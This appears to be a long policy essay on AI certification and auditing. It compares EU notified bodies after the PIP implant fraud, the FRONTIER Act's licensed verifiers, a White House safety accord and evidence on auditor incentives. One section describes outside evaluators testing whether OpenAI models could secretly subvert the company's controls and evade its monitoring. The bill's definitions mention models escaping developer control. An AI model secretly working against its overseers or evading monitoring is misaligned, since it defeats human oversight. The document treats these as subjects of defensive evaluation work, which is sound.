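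PIP's breast implants carried the CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had been PIP's notified body since 1997 and certified its quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file. On paper, PIP used an approved medical silicone and its procedures looked sound.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. During that period, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Surgeons in Marseille had been reporting unusual numbers of ruptures since 2008, but French officials did not inspect the company and find the unapproved silicone until March 2010.

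PIP went into liquidation the same month. In 2013 a French criminal court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for aggravated fraud. The company had no money to compensate the women, and many of them sued the certifier.

One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law had required of the certifier.

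The Court of Justice answered in February 2017, in *Schmitt* (C-219/15), that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also said that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that the conditions under which a patient can claim damages from one are a matter for national law. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

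French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held that it was and ordered it to pay an initial €3,000 to each of about 1,700 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, finding that the company had done what the law required. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered the certifier to pay €60 million to some 20,000 women. France's highest civil court overturned the Aix judgment in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after PIP went out of business.

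The German and French results conflict less than they appear to, because *Schmitt* excused a notified body only as long as nothing looked wrong, and judges could differ about whether PIP's records should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious.

TÜV Rheinland was deceived in the PIP case, and a public certifier that announced its visits and looked only at documents would probably have been deceived too. The case therefore doesn't prove that private certifiers go easy on paying clients, though it is sometimes presented that way. The fee may still have mattered indirectly. The law at the time allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but a company that depends on its clients' goodwill has little reason to make them unless it has to.

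### Stricter rules, fewer certifiers

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies audit manufacturers unannounced, and it arranged for teams from several countries to inspect the notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made both mandatory. A notified body must now visit a manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its products.

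The AI Act only partly follows this example. AI systems in medical devices will get the unannounced visits because the medical device rules also apply to them. The AI Act's own procedure, which covers facial recognition, requires periodic audits and gives the certifier access to the developer's premises, but it has no provision for unannounced visits. The certifier may run further tests during an audit but doesn't have to. PIP needed barrels of a different silicone to sell a product its certifier hadn't approved. An AI developer could do the same by switching models on its servers, and an auditor who read only the documentation might never notice.

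The tightening also reduced the number of notified bodies. About 80 could certify medical devices around the time of the scandal. Each had to apply again under the new regulation, and only about 20 had been designated when it took effect in May 2021. The number had recovered to about 50 by 2025. Some of the bodies that disappeared were presumably ones the reform was meant to remove, but manufacturers who depended on them had to wait for another body. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,000 applications under the new rules and received about 2,000 certificates. The EU responded in 2023 by postponing the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

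### Are there enough certifiers for AI?

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act by late 2026 is probably zero or very close to it. The companies furthest along had announced accreditation, not designation. DEKRA (2026), a German inspection company, said on March 10 that it was the first to be accredited for biometric AI. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation two weeks later. Both were accredited by the Dutch accreditation council. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described DEKRA as "officially authorized", which blurs the difference between accreditation and designation. According to a notice from TÜV SÜD, another certifier, the procedures for designating notified bodies are still under way. The Commission must keep a public list of notified bodies (European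 Commission, *Article 35*), so the first designations should be easy to spot.

Some governments are also late. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but Germany's implementing law cleared the country's upper house only in July 2026. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, welcomed the law in *KI-MIG* (2026) and called for the notification procedures to follow quickly.

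Team-NB, the European association of companies that certify medical devices, expects a bottleneck. While the amendments were still under discussion, it warned that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half before the rules for products take effect. In that time, the authorities would have to designate the notified bodies, which would then have to assess every medical device that contains high-risk AI. Late standards would make each assessment harder. Team-NB complained that almost two years had already gone largely unused and predicted "a failed implementation of the AI Act" for medical devices.

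Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier path to designation, so its warning deserves some skepticism, but the queue after the PIP reforms suggests that it is more than lobbying. The single application and the temporary power for existing bodies, both now law, partly address its concerns. But certifiers of AI also need people who understand both machine learning and the product that uses it, such as an insulin pump, and AI companies can usually pay those people more.

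A shortage of certifiers puts pressure on lawmakers as well as developers. If hundreds of manufacturers can't get a certificate in time, a government can either keep useful products off the market or postpone the requirement. The EU chose to postpone for medical devices, and it has now postponed the AI rules once, before they took effect. A patient who needs a device that is still awaiting certification might welcome the delay, though critics will call it weakness.

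### General-purpose models go another way

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise their developers. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but can release it without anyone's prior approval.

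A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. These evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The developer has to give them enough access, time and information, and can't store or analyze their test runs without permission.

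A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is, by the code's definition, at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to make the job attractive to evaluators.

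External evaluators also lack most of what gives a notified body its authority. No government designates them, and the developer judges whether they are qualified. They produce evidence for the report that the developer sends to the AI Office, and an unfavorable finding doesn't stop the release. Following the code doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity, according to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, though they can rely on the code to show how they comply.

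The Commission can act after the fact. Enforcement of these rules began on August 2, 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). TÜV-Verband wants independent bodies to test powerful models before they reach the market. Its members would be obvious candidates for the work, but they would first have to find enough people able to do it.

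## Licensed private verifiers in the United States

European notified bodies check developers against requirements that lawmakers and standards committees write. Several American proposals would give private certifiers a larger job. The government would specify the result it wants, such as a low accident rate, and the certifiers would work out how to achieve it.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then ran policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private companies or nonprofits to regulate AI developers. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes that regulators must achieve. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Each regulator writes its own detailed rules, inspects its clients and competes with other regulators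 for business. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcomes and withdraws the licenses of those that don't.

For example, a state might tolerate up to 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles driven by self-driving cars. One private regulator might review its clients' code, another might make them drive a million simulated miles, and a third might put recorders in the cars and study near misses. Officials would count crashes, so they wouldn't need to know in advance which method is best. If one regulator's clients had 14 serious crashes per 100 million miles, it would have to improve or lose its license.

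*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes optional certification. Developers who chose it would get protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with a model. Fathom proposed a similar voluntary scheme in California, where it became SB 813, and Connecticut's pilot relies on the same kind of verifier.

Hadfield and Clark don't need to offer developers legal protection, because nobody can opt out of their scheme.

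### Does a market solve the problem?

The case for regulatory markets starts from the government's lack of expertise. Legislators can say that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but few of them could design a test for it, and agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries. A private verifier can pay more and specialize. But someone in government still has to license the verifiers, and an official who couldn't design a good test may not recognize one in an application. A legislature could also pay for the expertise itself. Government institutes already test frontier models, so the shortage is partly due to budgets.

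Supporters also argue that fixed rules become outdated. A law that named a particular test in 2024 might now require developers to run one that every new model passes. A limit on crashes stays useful as the technology changes, and private verifiers can update their methods without waiting for a vote, though they may still be too slow. Krywko reports that frontier AI is evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate it, which is as much a problem for private verifiers as for public ones. The goals that stay useful longest also tend to be vague, which leaves the verifier to decide how much risk is acceptable.

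The most doubtful claim is that competition rewards better methods. The verifiers' customers are developers, who may prefer a lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government keeps verifiers honest by measuring outcomes, so verifiers can compete only on how efficiently they reach the required level of safety.

That works for crashes, which happen often enough to count, but much less well for catastrophes. Suppose two verifiers have three clients each. The strict verifier holds each client's risk of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year, while the lenient one lets it reach 1 in 100. After five years, the strict verifier has a 98.5 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has an 86 percent chance. Officials would most likely see two clean records, while developers would know which verifier was easier to satisfy.

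For catastrophic risks, the government therefore has to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires the expertise it was assumed to lack. Regulatory markets look more promising for frequent harms, such as a medical chatbot's wrong answers about drug doses. However, the main federal bill on licensed verifiers covers only catastrophic risks.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said he had supported Obernolte and Trahan's initial draft so that they could develop a better bill, and credited researchers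 and civil society groups with helping improve it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition wouldn't cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of patients one at a time, regardless of how many died, because each case would be a separate incident.

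The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Register with the government, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an auditor every year |
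| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for ongoing assessment |

The bill's computing threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares startups. But an independent lab that had spent $12 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with neither an auditor nor an IVO. That is odd, because the bill recognizes elsewhere that a model can be dangerous even when only its developer uses it.

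The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. It would have to consider gains in training efficiency, but such gains are mainly a reason to lower the thresholds, since they let companies build a dangerous model with less computing power.

### Following the plan and having a good one

The annual auditor would check whether the developer follows its published plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The IVO would assess whether that plan and the developer's precautions are good enough.

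Suppose a developer promises in its plan that its safeguards will block at least 95 percent of requests for help making a dangerous virus. In tests, they block 96 percent. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the tests and met its target. The IVO might point out that a determined person will ask more than once. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The IVO could therefore find the precautions inadequate even though the developer kept its promise.

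The auditor doesn't need a license. It must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Its report must describe the developer's internal controls and any significant departures from the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

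This audit is the only outside check the bill requires for developers in the middle tier. These developers have some reason to write modest plans, because an auditor can't fault them for missing targets that aren't in their plans. The Commerce Department would limit this by setting minimum requirements for the plans.

Very large developers would need both kinds of check, and nothing in the text seems to stop one organization from carrying out both. The IVO gets somewhat better access than the annual auditor. It can ask for any unredacted records, systems and staff interviews it reasonably needs, and the developer's security restrictions must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If an access limit materially restricts the IVO's work, the IVO must say so in its report. The developer can forbid the annual auditor to take notes or remove documents.

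### Getting and losing an IVO license

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend corrections and check that developers made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that *every* element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Taken literally, the second requirement is very demanding, because applicants would have to show that their methods ensure a result that researchers still disagree about how to measure.

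The independence requirement is also awkward. An IVO's customers for this work would be a few very large AI companies. Each would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, which raises the usual objection to companies paying their own assessors. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on any of several findings:

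- The IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it badly enough to impair its work.
- Something has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified did not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed in its other duties under the bill, such as reporting.

The finding about failed models has an exception. The IVO keeps its license if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer caused the failure by not making them. This is fair to an IVO whose client ignores it. It also gives every IVO a reason to recommend more corrections than it thinks necessary, because an unnecessary warning does it little harm, while failing to give a needed one could end its business.

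The requirement to hire an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. If no applicant met the standard, the requirement would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have to report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

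The bill defines mitigation as "acceptable" if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. It doesn't specify whose benefits count, who predicts them, or how to weigh deaths against money.

This leaves a lot open, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits but worries that it could help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the epidemic would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of it is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model is acceptable, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it isn't. Today's tests can hardly distinguish these two probabilities. A more useful model may also lawfully be more dangerous, since a model with expected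 benefits of $200 billion would pass at either probability.

Someone has to make these judgments, and the bill divides them among several people.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The general test, that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Congress |
| The minimum requirements for developers' plans and for IVOs' assessments | The Under Secretary |
| The risk thresholds in a particular developer's plan | The developer |
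| The tests and methods for judging that developer | The IVO proposes them and the Under Secretary approves them |
| Whether the developer's mitigation is acceptable, and what should change | The IVO |
| Whether to make those changes | The developer, unless the Under Secretary's rules require them |
| Whether to restrict or stop a model that poses an imminent risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Whether the IVO's judgments were good enough for it to keep its license | The Under Secretary |

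Congress sets the general test, but in practice the IVO's estimate of a very small probability would often decide whether a model counted as acceptable. The Under Secretary could overrule that estimate indirectly by threatening the IVO's license. A careful Under Secretary might use this power to stop IVOs from becoming lenient, while a political one might use it to make an IVO tougher on one developer than on another.

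### What the IVO can do about a bad result

An IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the findings before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing how it was responding to the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

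If new information made an earlier finding invalid, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

A bad report would not by itself keep a model off the market. A large developer needs a current registration to operate, but the registration covers matters such as its name, owners and contacts, not safety. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offenses such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to respond to it. No fine clearly applies to a developer that responds on time but declines to follow the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might fill this gap, but it is unclear whether the provision is about developers or IVOs.

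The IVO has more influence in an emergency. If it determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order against the model. The 72 hours begin only when the IVO makes its determination, so an IVO that takes too long to assess alarming evidence could meet the deadline and still refer the matter too late.

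These powers are weaker than those Hadfield and Clark proposed for private regulators, which would write rules that developers had to follow. An IVO under this bill gives a compulsory second opinion, and its main power is to alert the government. A favorable report gives the developer no immunity or legal presumption of care. The bill instead protects the IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in narrow cases of willful misconduct.

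### What would happen to state audit laws

The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for independent audits, transparency and incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Illinois would therefore lose its mandatory annual audit. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own AI purchases.

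California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot would probably survive, because neither requires developers to do anything. They may even become more important, since a state could still reward developers for audits it could no longer require.

The sponsors want to avoid a different set of rules in every state, and a developer that must satisfy three slightly different audits does waste some effort. The timing is harder to defend, because the restriction on states would apply as soon as the bill became law, while federal compliance audits would become mandatory a year later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire an IVO. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days, compulsory IVO assessments would begin about 18 months after the bill became law at the earliest. In the meantime, the largest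 developers might face no compulsory outside audit in any state.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it appears to have gone no further by early December. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. OpenAI has also discussed creating an industry standards body with Google and Anthropic. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted an organization like FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. A single body would test models before release, so developers could not choose among competing verifiers.

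### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, while the bill was in committee, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

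*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. It looks in particular for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into computer systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

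Each company hires its own auditor. The accord has no equivalent of the Under Secretary to license auditors or remove bad ones, and the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor checks whether the company's controls are working. That could be more demanding than the FRONTIER Act's annual audit, which is mainly a check of whether a company kept to its plan. But the auditor doesn't have to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

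People who audit technology companies have noticed the lack of rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that without such rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and both firms could gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals, though the warning could still be right.

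The accord originally set no dates. The White House announced several after officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on December 3. By December 31, Stan reports, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim to have" its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

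The order of these dates is strange because it lets a company hire its auditor a month before settling the standards for what the auditor will examine. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter, but it would then be judging controls it had helped design.

The public may not see what the auditors find. Under the accord, their reports go to the board committee, and neither Mascellino's account nor the December announcement mentions a duty to publish them or give them to the government. If the reports stay private, outsiders could confirm that a company had hired an auditor without learning whether its controls had failed.

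A company that does nothing under the accord breaks a promise but not the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a decision to keep relying on self-regulation.

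A company that ignored the accord could still face legal action for deceiving customers or investors if it falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. It might also worry about angering an administration that had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Such pressure may well work, but it depends on how much the government of the day cares about the promise and how it feels about the company.

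### The first auditors

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the groups credible partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to hire them.

The scope of the work varies. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions. It will test four claims:

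- Training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI's monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

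Apollo's agreement goes further on publication than the accord appears to. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

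Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that the firm values its independence.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Under the November agreements, OpenAI instead gives each assessor the resources it considers necessary for a particular evaluation. Mowshowitz hopes this is a first step toward the access Altman promised.

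The four organizations might not all qualify as IVOs if the FRONTIER Act passed. Each would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary would decide how much paid work for developers was too much. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI catastrophes. An Under Secretary who agreed with these critics might try to write conflict-of-interest rules that shut out some of the few organizations already doing this work.

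## Who chooses and pays the certifier

OpenAI chose the four groups it hired in November, pays at least some of them, and can hire someone else next time. Most certifiers work on similar terms. This arrangement is called developer-pays in AI and issuer-pays in credit ratings, where companies pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls developer-pays the key design flaw in American plans for licensed verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act.

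### How an honest certifier becomes lenient

Suppose a certifier has four clients, each paying it $5 million a year. To pass, a client's new model must block 95 percent of dangerous requests. It blocks 94 percent if the testers count partly dangerous answers as failures and 96 percent if they don't, and either method is defensible. If the certifier picks the strict method, it may lose the client and a quarter of its income. If it picks the mild one, it will probably face no consequences for years. Nobody has offered a bribe or invented a number, and the staff may sincerely believe the mild method is better.

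Lenient certification can spread even if no certifier thinks about money. In a simple example, 100 developers are split evenly between strict certifiers, who fail 40 percent of their clients each year, and lenient ones, who fail 20 percent. Every developer that fails moves to the other group. After one year the lenient certifiers have 60 clients, and eventually they have about two-thirds of the market, although no certifier has changed its standards.

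Letting the developer choose and pay the certifier does have advantages. The company that creates the risk pays for the checking, and it may be more open with a certifier it picked and trusts. Whether these advantages outweigh the pressure toward leniency is partly an empirical question, and two studies from outside AI bear on it directly.

### What happened when S&P changed its customers

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds but charged different parties.

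Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so Moody's ratings serve as a control.

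The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker issuer credit, where S&P or the issuer had more reason to want a high rating. This suggests that S&P was responding to its new customers.

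*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable reading of the same episode. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. This may be because companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. S&P might therefore have been too harsh before 1974, when it knew less.

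Both explanations could be partly right. A company with weak credit has more reason to press for a generous rating, but also more reason to disclose its finances and explain them. The study by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that the payer affected the ratings, but weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate, since the best test of a rating is whether the bond defaults.

The same trade-off could arise in AI if developers told auditors they chose more than they would tell other auditors. But a law can require developers to give access to whoever does the audit, which would preserve much of this benefit without letting developers choose their auditors.

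### The factories of Gujarat

The second study independently measured the factories' actual emissions. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

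A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, and an honest firm could hardly match their prices.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four features:

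- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

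The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges re-measured emissions at plants in both groups.

| Result | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
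| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the re-checks showed that 59 percent did.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference. These firms were much more impartial when they had a financial incentive to be, although some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client.

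Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Duflo and colleagues explain the uneven result by how the regulator punished violations. It saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, and they cleaned up the most. Plants slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report, but the worst offenders faced a real threat. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More accurate AI audits might likewise achieve little if nobody acted on the findings.

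### Which part of the package worked?

Random assignment, central payment and re-checks all began together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and the pollution auditors reported under the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. There was no similar rise in the pollution reported at the other plants. This suggests the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time.

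Weaker evidence suggests that the re-checks mattered too. When the colleges began re-checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those plants. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central fund.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some re-checks. If assigned auditors could set their own fees, they could demand a large payment from a plant that could not go elsewhere. A fixed fee stops auditors from openly charging more, and re-checks make a secret payment riskier. These protections matter even more for AI developers, who may lose far more from a delayed release than they pay for an audit.

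Re-checking would be harder in AI. A second team can easily rerun an AI test on a saved copy of the model, just as engineers can return to a chimney ten days later with the same equipment. But an IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and neither the first team nor the second can measure that.

*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* suggests checking each auditor's work against that of competing auditors and government institutes, and against faults that outsiders find for a reward. These comparisons could expose an auditor who repeatedly misses serious problems, but would be less useful for spotting one who exaggerates minor ones.

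### Does reputation keep certifiers honest?

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) uses a mathematical model to examine when a rating agency's concern for its reputation is enough to keep it honest.

In the model, a rating agency privately judges whether an investment is good or bad, and is sometimes wrong. It then gives a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no issuer wants to publish a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. If the agency lies and the investment fails, investors find out and ignore it from then on.

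The agency therefore gains by calling a bad investment good when

*F* > *a* × *p* × *R*,

where *F* is the fee, *a* is the probability that the agency's private judgment is right, *p* is the probability that a bad investment fails, and *R* is the future profit the agency would lose if investors caught it.

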